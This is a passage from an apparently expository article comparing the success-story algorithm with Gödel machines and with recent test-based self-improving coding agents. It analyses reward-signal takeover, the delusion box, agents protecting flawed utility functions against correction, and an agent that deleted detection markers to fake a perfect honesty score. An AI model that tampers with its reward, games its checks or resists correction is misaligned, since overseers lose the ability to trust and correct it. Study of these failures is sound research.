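Now suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that takes 1 percent of the learner's time. The learner does about 0.5 percent more work, and its reward rises from 0.10 to about 0.1005 per step. With the same chance variation as before, SSA would need about 700,000 steps before the change and as many after it to have an 84 percent chance of keeping it.

The Gödel machine can derive the speed-up from its hardware axioms without measuring any reward. To prove the rewrite useful, it also needs an axiom about reward, but a simple one may be enough, such as that each finished piece of work brings the same expected reward. With 10 million steps left, the speed-up brings about 5,000 extra rewards, while a rewrite that takes 100 steps loses about 10. As with any rewrite, the proof must also cover what the proof searcher does afterwards.

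SSA can detect a speed-up only if it leads to more reward per unit of time. If the experimenters measure time only by counting actions, as in the maze experiments of *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, SSA would treat the faster subroutine like a useless change, even if the saved computing time mattered to the people paying for the computer.

### An investment that pays off later

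Suppose a learner earns 1 per step until time 100 and then changes its policy. It earns nothing for the next 50 steps because it is building a tool, and with the tool it earns 3 per step. At a time $t$ after 150, its reward rate since the change is

$$\frac{3(t-150)}{t-100}.$$

This exceeds the old rate of 1 only when $t$ is greater than 175. If SSA stored a tag at time 100 and runs again at any time up to 175, it undoes the change. For a life of 1,000 steps, the possible totals are:

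| What happens | Total reward |
|---|---|
| The learner never builds the tool | 1,000 |
| SSA undoes the change at time 160 | 970 |
| The change survives | 2,650 |

The early test produces the worst result, because the learner has paid for the tool but no longer uses it.

The Gödel machine counts all the reward from time 100 to the end of its life, which is 2,550 with the tool and 900 without it. If its axioms imply that the tool will work, it can justify the investment. It would reject the investment if its life ended at time 175 or earlier, because the tool would not have increased its total reward by then. Both rules have the same break-even point, but the investment must pass it by the next test under SSA and by the end of the machine's life under the Gödel machine's rule.

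The difference grows when the return is small. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that spends 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. Suppose it has already worked for 10 years at a reward of 1 per year, then earns nothing for 10 years and 1.2 per year for the last 80. The investment is worthwhile because it brings a reward of 96 over those 90 years instead of 90. But SSA would undo it at any test up to year 70, so the policy would have to postpone evaluation for 60 years to keep the change.

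Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that SSA's strategy looks greedy, but reply that the learner can learn how greedy to be, because its policy can delay the calls to SSA. This helps only if the learner already delays those calls long enough when it makes an investment whose reward comes late, perhaps because it learned to do so from smaller investments with similar delays.

### Reward that falls for outside reasons

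A learner makes parts for a customer who pays 1 for each. It produces 0.10 parts per step, and a self-modification raises this to 0.12. At the same time, the customer cuts the price to 0.70 for unrelated reasons. Reward falls from 0.10 to 0.084 per step, so SSA undoes the self-modification, and the learner goes back to its old output and earns 0.07 per step.

A rising price causes the opposite error. If the customer raises the price to 1.50, SSA will keep a change that cuts output to 0.08 parts per step, because reward rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The old policy would now have earned 0.15.

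A steady downward trend raises the improvement a change must make to survive. If the price falls by 10 percent from one test to the next, only changes that raise output by more than 11 percent survive, apart from lucky ones. A learner could then find ten improvements of 5 percent each and lose them all.

If the Gödel machine's axioms state that the price is always positive and doesn't depend on output, it can prove in a few steps that more parts mean more reward, however the price changes. But the price may depend on output. If the customer cut the price because the learner was producing more, the learner's modification itself reduced reward from 0.10 to 0.084, so SSA would be right to undo it and the Gödel machine would be wrong to make it.

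In the 1997 maze experiment with seven goals, the later goals were farther away, and longer paths earned less reward. The reward rate would therefore have fallen as these goals were added, even for an agent that found each one immediately. SSA undid many changes at these points, which Schmidhuber and colleagues call a "safety net effect", and this helped overall. But SSA judges changes only by reward totals, so it would also have undone well-suited changes if they had coincided with the same drop in reward.

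A learner could reduce the effect of a trend by alternating between its old and new policies in short turns, so that both meet similar conditions. SSA doesn't do this. Alternating suits changes that take effect quickly, such as a faster way to make parts. It would fail for the learner that builds a tool, because the old policy's turns would interrupt the building.

### Taking over the reward signal

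Suppose the lever learner's rewards arrive through a cable, and it discovers how to put a signal on the cable that counts as a reward of 1 at every step. Its designers wanted it to find the better lever. If reward is measured as received, both rules accept this change.

Under SSA, the change easily passes the test because the measured reward rate rises from 0.24 to 1 per step. This is the maximum rate, so no later change can increase it, and SSA's test requires a strict increase. SSA therefore keeps this change and undoes every later one, which blocks further learning.

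Repairing the cable doesn't correct the learner's behaviour quickly either. Suppose the learner pulled levers for 1,000 steps and then controlled the signal for another 1,000. The designers then repair the cable so that only real payouts get through. The learner now earns nothing, because it no longer pulls the levers. Even if SSA runs at regular intervals, it doesn't undo the takeover for about another 3,170 steps, because the average reward since the takeover stays above 0.24 until then.

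The Gödel machine compares 5,000 rewards from the takeover over the remaining 5,000 steps with about 1,200 from the levers. If its axioms describe the cable correctly, it may be able to prove that the takeover is useful. Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom fits this case, since it gives reward for a pattern of input bits, whatever caused the pattern. He also mentions environments in which the best behaviour is to activate a pleasure centre repeatedly, and calls them uninteresting.

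Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies this problem using a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any input with another. The agents are idealized, with unlimited computing power, and most of the arguments are informal.

Let $P$ be the probability that an agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth more than $P$, because the agent gets the maximum reward if the box exists. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent hopes for the maximum reward in every world without a box. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

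$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With the lever learner's average of 0.24, this happens at a probability of about 57 percent.

Ring and Orseau conclude that agents that pursue a goal defined by their inputs, or try to predict their inputs, would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge of the world would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. In a footnote, they add that the Gödel machine's design would not prevent an agent from using the box.

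They also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. Under certain conditions, an agent that gets all its reward from the box behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive unchanged. A Gödel machine could have a similar incentive, since its utility function depends on how long it expects to live. After taking over the cable, it might judge a rewrite to be an improvement if it kept people away from the cable.

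### What protecting the utility function prevents

This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's assurance that the machine won't adopt a utility function with empty promises of reward, because changing the function is different from changing its inputs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

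Whether the agent enters the command depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent that Everitt and colleagues call "hedonistic" judges each future by the function it will have then, so it enters the command, which makes every future look perfect. Their "realistic" agent judges the future by its present function and accounts for how the change will affect its behaviour. It can predict that after the command it would have no reason to play well and would lose games, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose equally good actions.

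The Gödel machine doesn't start with an optimal policy, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the target theorem compares both futures using the present utility function and includes the behaviour of the new code, so the machine has the same reason to reject the command.

Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't prevent the chess agent from altering the chess program so that the program reports a win after every move. The utility function stays the same but returns its highest value because its input is false. The lever learner does the same with the cable.

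The theorem also assumes that the agent's inputs don't depend on whether it has modified itself, so it doesn't cover a machine that someone pays to adopt a new utility function. A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function, so if the designers made a mistake in it, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

One remedy is to define utility by the state of the world instead of the input. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment, and shows that such an agent won't change its utility function to one that lets it deceive itself. A Gödel machine could use this approach because its utility function may refer to the environment directly. If utility counts only real payouts from the levers, taking over the cable reduces it from about 1,200 to zero. The machine then needs true axioms about what its inputs reveal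 about the levers. SSA has no model in which to define such a goal, so its designers have to secure the signal.

### Errors, assumptions and costs

The table leaves out the takeover of the signal, which is an error in what the two rules count as reward.

| | Success-story algorithm | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances | Changes followed by more reward through luck or outside causes | Rewrites whose proofs rest on false or contradictory axioms |
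| Wrong refusals | Good changes followed by bad luck, a general fall in reward or a test that comes too early | Good rewrites that have no proof, or none that the searcher finds in time |
| Reversibility | SSA can restore the old policy, but not the world | A return to the old code requires a new proof |
| Assumptions | Changes that have passed every test so far will stay useful | The axioms are true of the hardware, the rewards and the environment |
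| Cost | Time spent under bad changes, and storage for old policy values | Computing time for the proof search, and the work of writing axioms |

A wrongly accepted change tends to last longer in the Gödel machine than under SSA. The lever learner whose axioms swap the two reward probabilities shifts 0.1 of probability to the worse lever, which lowers its true expected reward from 0.24 to 0.20 per step. SSA would undo this change about 85 percent of the time in a test with 200 steps on each side. The Gödel machine would need a proof that changing back is better, but the same axioms still assign the worse lever the higher reward probability.

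Fallenstein and Soares write that machines that reason about their successors may approve obviously bad changes or reject obviously good ones. Designers can reduce one kind of error only by risking more of the other. SSA has a similar tradeoff in how long it waits before a test. A short wait undoes good changes before their rewards arrive, while a long one leaves harmful changes in force.

### A success-story learner inside a Gödel machine

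Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine's method "theoretically much more powerful" than SSA, which doesn't necessarily favour provably optimal changes. This is a fair judgement where true axioms are available and the machine can find the proofs, as may be the case for the faster subroutine. In the environment without axioms, SSA usually keeps a good change that the Gödel machine can't make.

He also suggests that SSA and his other earlier methods could supply the Gödel machine's initial policy. The solver would then be an SSA learner that changes its own probabilities by trial and error, without proofs. This is compatible with the rule that every rewrite needs a proof, because these changes are part of running the initial program. Everitt and colleagues similarly treat Q-learning as a single fixed policy whose responses change with experience.

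Such a machine could pick up small gains from experience while its searcher looked for provable improvements such as faster subroutines. But if the search takes a tenth of the computing time and slows the solver accordingly, a reward rate that had risen from 0.10 to 0.11 drops to 0.099, slightly below where it started.

The two rules can also interfere with each other. Suppose the searcher finds the tool-building change at time 100, and the solver will call SSA at time 160. If SSA can undo the change, switching brings a reward of only 870 over the rest of the machine's life, compared with 900 for carrying on. The target theorem is then false, so the searcher can't prove it from sound axioms. It would have to propose a larger rewrite that also postpones the call to SSA or prevents SSA from undoing the new code, which would bring a reward of 2,550.

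A solver that learns also makes it harder to calculate what would happen without the rewrite, since the SSA learner might improve by itself. The machine can use an upper limit instead of an exact prediction. Suppose the axioms limit reward to 2 per step without the tool and 3 with it, and the tool always takes 50 steps to build. Without the tool, the machine can earn at most 1,800 from time 100, however much the SSA learner improves. Waiting to build the tool doesn't help either, because each step of delay replaces a reward of 3 with one of at most 2. The machine can therefore prove that it should start building now.

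## Recent self-improving agents that use tests in place of proofs

Since 2025, several research groups have built self-improving programs that are named after the Gödel machine but contain no proof searcher. Most are coding agents, which consist of a language model and ordinary code around it. The code gives the model its instructions, lets it edit files and run commands, and determines when the model has finished. A coding agent can work on any program, including this surrounding code. The surrounding code is the policy that the agent modifies, while the language model stays fixed.

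The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces one line of work from Gödel Agent, which rewrites itself while it runs, to the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the naming pattern and describes coding agents that improve through "comparative evolution".

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluate a changed agent by running it on test problems. This is possible because a programmer can copy an agent and reset its files, which avoids the single-life problem.

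### An archive instead of undoing changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that starts with one simple coding agent and keeps every later version that still works. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
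3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it ranks near the top. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

These numbers are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Hidden tests determine whether the agent has solved each task.

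If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, the program picks it as a parent with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so the program still picks it about half as often as the better agent.

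The program doesn't test whether a change was an improvement. The score affects only how often the program builds on the new agent, and a change that lowers the score stays in the archive. The success-story algorithm (SSA) has a single current policy, so it must either keep or undo each change. Like SSA, the program can't remove an early change and keep the later ones built on it, but it can return to the version before that change without losing the later versions.

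In the main run, two agents in the line that led to the eventual winner scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that undid every change followed by a lower score would have ended that line at iteration 4.

### What the archive contributed

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The program improved how the agent used the same language model. For example, it replaced a tool that could only overwrite whole files with one that replaces a chosen piece of text, and it had the agent attempt a task several times and select the best attempt.

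The table compares the full program with three reduced versions on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The first agent scored 14.0 percent on the Polyglot subset.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
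| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version cannot return to an earlier agent after a bad change, and it hardly improved. Bad changes were common. Even in the full program, only 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code. The figure was 32.5 percent when the first agent made all the modifications, which suggests that the agents got better at modifying themselves. None of the three versions uses an undo rule like SSA's, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping an archive is better than undoing changes.

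The comparison also isn't quite fair. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that each of the last two versions cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench Verified, less than half as much as the full program. On Polyglot, three runs of the full program averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there didn't come from a single lucky run.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent. The best agent from SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2 percent. But when the researchers gave the best Polyglot agent two other models, it scored only 1.2 or 1.3 points higher than the first agent, which is weak support for their claim that the improvements are general.

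The model that suggests improvements receives the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested hard-coding the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

### An edit that defeated the test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues did find cheating in a smaller experiment. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a command when it hadn't, and made up the output. To test whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix this, they scored each agent on how well it prevented these false reports.

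To detect invented tool uses, the agent's code added special markers to its record whenever the model actually used a tool. If the model later imitated the record in its own text, it copied the markers too, and the scoring program counted an invented tool use. The agents had instructions not to change the markers.

In 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as removing invented tool use from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, by removing from the record the markers that the scoring program counted. The model could still invent results, but the program no longer detected them.

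The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents. This kind of cheating happened more often when they left the code visible. The case resembles the lever learner that takes over its reward cable, except that here the experimenters could inspect the edit. An automatic rule based on the score would have ranked the cheating agent above the honest one.

### Crediting an agent for its descendants

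The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026; first version October 2025). They argue that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a mediocre one may start a line that keeps improving.

Their alternative is to score an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends:

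$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right].$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. This formula assumes that the search finally picks the agent with the highest true score.

During the search, nobody knows what the clade will eventually contain. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore estimates CMP by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

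| Agent | Own results | Results of its two children | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 and 4 of 20 | 21/60 = 0.35 |
| B | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 and 14 of 20 | 33/60 = 0.55 |

A rule based on an agent's own score would modify A next, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would probably modify B. The machine uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each agent from the range its results make plausible and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even if its average is low.

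SSA also credits an early change for later ones, but it counts all reward that comes after the change, whatever caused it. CMP counts only the results of agents that inherit the change. All agents face the same tasks, so an outside event such as a fall in prices can't count against one agent and not another. In both methods, though, failed changes count against the earlier change they built on.

Pooling test results across a clade can underestimate its CMP, because CMP depends only on the best agent in the clade. Suppose one child solves 90 percent of its tasks and four others each solve 10 percent. With 20 tests per child, the pooled rate is 26 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the good child gets 100 tests and the others get 5 each, the pooled rate is about 77 percent.

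To choose the final agent, the program compares a low percentile of each agent's plausible success rates. An agent that has solved 9 of 10 tasks has a higher average than one that has solved 80 of 100, but its first percentile is about 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the other. Using a low percentile makes the program less likely to pick an agent that was lucky in a few tests.

One agent in these experiments changed its own procedure so that a single request to modify itself led to several modifications in a row. Like the lever learner's decision to adjust more often, such a change may be useful only because of the later changes it leads to.

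### How much better the choices were

After each search, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the estimates with the best score that each agent's descendants had reached. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78 for the pooled estimate and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the pooled estimate had a clearly higher correlation with or without the weights.

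Starting from 40 percent on the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time for the same number of tests, 517 processor hours instead of 1,231. Part of this saving comes from running modifications and tests in parallel rather than from the better estimate.

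The paper's title claims "human-level" development of coding agents. The evidence comes from SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. The best agent from a longer search solved 57.3 percent of them using GPT-5. The best human-designed agent with checked results solved 56.7 percent using a different model. On the 207 tasks that did not occur in the search, the lead was one task. With GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 11 more of those 207 tasks than its starting version did, an increase from 34.8 to 40.1 percent, which is better evidence that the search found something useful.

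None of these scores is the state of the art in October 2026. Both machines used models from 2024 and 2025, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their agent fell short of the best closed-source systems even then. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

### When clade metaproductivity could replace a proof

Theorem 1 of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* connects CMP with the original Gödel machine. It states that a program that could look up exact CMP values would make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

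- Only the score of the final agent counts, and the machine earns nothing along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- The machine's axioms are complete and fully describe the utility function.
- The number of modifications is finite and known, and each costs one unit of the budget.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.

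In this simplified setting, the Gödel machine always holds two agents, a parent and its child. It accepts or rejects the child, and the agent it keeps then produces the next child. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of the two.

Suppose the parent scores 0.50 and the child 0.45, with three modifications left. If the expected final score is 0.55 when continuing from the parent and 0.60 when continuing from the child, the machine should accept the child. These expected scores are their CMP values. The machine can't return to any other agent, so its final agent must come from the clade of the one it chooses. A program given both values only has to pick the larger one.

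The theorem is correct, but its assumptions remove most of what makes the Gödel machine difficult. The original Gödel machine has only one life, loses reward while it searches for proofs, and can miss improvements that have no proof. Like the target theorem, CMP compares the whole future after each choice, but a program that is given this information in advance doesn't need a proof.

The actual Huxley-Gödel Machine has only the pooled estimate. The theorem does not bound this estimate's error, so the machine does not have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

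### A budget for mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) keeps the requirement that a program justify each change before making it, but replaces the proof with a statistical test that has a limited chance of error.

The program settles on a candidate and then compares it with the current version on fresh test data. One test counts only the tasks on which the two versions differ. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is one that only the current version solves. If the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss on each of these tasks. The program calculates the probability of getting at least this many wins if a fair coin decided each task, and accepts the candidate only if that probability is below a set level.

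A fixed level of 5 percent would not be enough for a program that keeps modifying itself. If it tested 100 useless candidates, it would accept five on average and at least one with a probability of 99.4 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget $\delta$ for the whole life of the program and divide it among the tests. In one of their schedules, test number $k$ gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

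The factor $6/\pi^2$ makes the levels sum to $\delta$, however many tests there are. The table shows the levels for a total budget of 5 percent. The last column gives the fewest wins that are enough if there are no losses.

| Test | Level | Wins needed without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 19 |

The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most $\delta$. Whatever happened before test $k$, a candidate that is no better passes that test with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The probability of at least one such mistake is therefore at most the sum of the $\alpha_k$, which is at most $\delta$. The tests needn't be independent, and later candidates may depend on earlier results.

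SSA has no such limit, so if all changes are useless, a few will still survive by chance. But SSA can remove a useless change later, while a Statistical Gödel Machine that accepts one by mistake has to find another change that beats it.

Every test uses up part of the budget, even if the candidate fails. The program can save budget by first screening candidates on other data and formally testing only the promising ones. When a test fails, the program can't simply add data and rerun it, because each rerun gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck.

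Wu and colleagues describe a betting test for programs that check the results repeatedly. The program starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets a fraction of it on the candidate in each comparison. The candidate passes test $k$ if the fortune reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the candidate is no better, the fortune doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most $\alpha_k$. If the program bets half its fortune each time, nine wins in a row are enough to pass the first test in the table, and 20 are enough to pass the tenth.

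### What the budget buys

In a demonstration with an image classifier, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 test images at random for each test. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, so the program accepted it and trained the second candidate from the improved version. The second candidate appeared 0.4 points better on the development data, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the fresh draws, so the program rejected it. A fixed level of 5 percent would have led to the same two decisions, so the demonstration shows that the procedure runs but not that dividing the budget helps.

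In one of the larger numerical experiments, the program spends 40 rounds adjusting a method for calculating integrals. When it accepted every candidate that did well in a short screening, it made at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, it made no bad changes and its final success rate was 77.7 percent instead of 75.8 percent, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at a fixed 5 percent level also produced no bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget.

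In four artificial settings, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4 percent to at most 0.2 percent, but the final results were worse than with the fixed level in all four. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more good changes. The budget makes little sense if useless changes are harmless and the program can correct bad ones later, but more sense if a bad change could do lasting damage.

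The test also becomes less sensitive as the program goes on. Suppose a candidate wins 55 percent of comparisons and loses the rest. With up to 512 comparisons and a level of 5 percent, one of the betting tests accepts it about 29 percent of the time. Another schedule sets the level for the tenth test at 0.045 percent, where the same betting test accepts the candidate under 5 percent of the time. Even the best possible test at that level, with the same number of comparisons, would accept it less than 15 percent of the time.

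If each test can provide only limited evidence, improvement must eventually stop. Suppose no possible set of test results is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good candidate as for a useless one. Test $k$ then accepts a candidate with probability at most $1{,}000\,\alpha_k$. If the $\alpha_k$ sum to a total budget of 5 percent, the program accepts at most 50 changes on average, even if it runs forever. It can avoid this limit by collecting more data for later tests, but not by resetting the budget whenever it runs low.

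A program can meet the guarantee without finding any improvement, by rejecting every candidate. Similarly, a learner that undoes every modification satisfies the success-story criterion. The guarantee covers only the average score on the chosen test, so a candidate may raise this average and still make rare but catastrophic errors, or make later improvements harder to find. The guarantee no longer applies if the world changes so that the test data no longer represent it.

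Wu and colleagues credit a 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, which had already applied similar rules to medical prediction software that changes after approval.

### When validation gains stop meaning anything

The Darwin and Huxley machines use the same benchmark tasks many times, so the best agent's score is likely to overstate its ability even if no agent cheats. Suppose 80 agents each have a 40 percent chance of solving any task, and all results are independent. If each agent tries 60 tasks, the best one will solve about 33, or 55 percent, by luck. Real agents' scores vary less than this because some tasks are easy for all of them and others are too hard for any, so the overestimate is likely to be smaller.

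The results from *Darwin Gödel Machine* probably include such an effect. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain almost a third smaller.

Wang and colleagues' *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* requires a complexity limit that covers every model the agent could reach by modifying itself, including those it never tries. Without this limit, no fixed amount of data is enough for all possible tasks, and a better score on a finite test does not guarantee real improvement.

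The margin in their acceptance rule depends on $\varepsilon$, the largest likely error in any measured score, and $\tau$, the smallest improvement worth making. The rule accepts a change only if the measured error rate falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. The factor 2 is necessary because the old version may have looked worse than it was and the new one better. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 points and $\tau$ is 1 point, the measured error rate has to fall by at least 7 points, so that the true improvement is at least 1 point even if both scores are off by 3 points.

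The value of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the complexity limit to the number of validation examples, so an agent that can reach models four times as complex needs about four times as much data for the same accuracy.

Under this rule, the agent can keep reusing the same validation data without an error budget, because $\varepsilon$ covers all models within the limit at once. But the designers must fix the limit and the thresholds before they see the data. The rule also caps the number of changes. If the true error rate starts at 50 percent, the best reachable model has 30 percent, and each change must lower the rate by at least 1 point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

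This framework is hard to apply to a coding agent because nobody knows a useful complexity limit for all the programs the agent could write around a language model, so $\varepsilon$ has no reliable value. The designers can still test the final agent on tasks not used in the search, as both research groups did.

The rule also needs protection, because an agent that pursues higher scores has an incentive to weaken a rule that blocks its changes. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the agent either can't modify the rule or can modify it only in ways that preserve the complexity limit. They admit that this leads to a regress, because whatever protects the rule must also be protected.

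The other designs also prevent the agent from changing how its modifications are judged. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains the archive or picks parents, and a Statistical Gödel Machine can't rewrite its tests or its budget. In this respect they are closer to SSA, which is also outside the policy, than to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has no fixed code.

### Evaluators that change too

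A fixed benchmark eventually becomes too easy, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents they judge. For example, one agent writes code while another reviews it, and the reviewer's verdicts help determine which versions are developed further.

As agents and evaluators change together, the agents may come to produce work that only those evaluators rate highly. To prevent this, the program divides the search into periods and uses the same evaluator for all agents within each period. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can replace the current one only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

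SSA does not recalculate past reward when the standard changes, so when the customer in the earlier example cut the price of parts, it compared reward at the old price with reward at the new one. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids mixing the two standards by scoring old agents again, which uses part of its budget.

The separate examples limit the drift but don't rule it out. If each evaluator's measured score may be wrong by up to 3 points, a replacement may be up to 6 points worse than the old evaluator. An evaluator that does well on the known examples may also still misjudge new kinds of work. In one such failure, reviewers were too lenient towards machine-written papers. To correct this, the researchers collected the papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine-written papers.

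On DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, the best agent solved 82.1 percent of tasks it had not seen during the search. The same kind of search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 percent. Both used GPT-6 Astra, which solved 68.8 percent in a standard set-up at the same low reasoning effort. In paper writing, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of papers, up from 21.8 percent, but this doesn't show that human reviewers would have accepted more of them.

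Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the task instead of the evaluator. Their agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Five searches used only walking on flat ground, while five others later added an obstacle that grew from period to period. The researchers then tested the reward functions on jumping, which none of the searches had used, so the agents had no opportunity to adapt to the test. All five searches with the growing obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without it. With so few searches, this difference could be chance.
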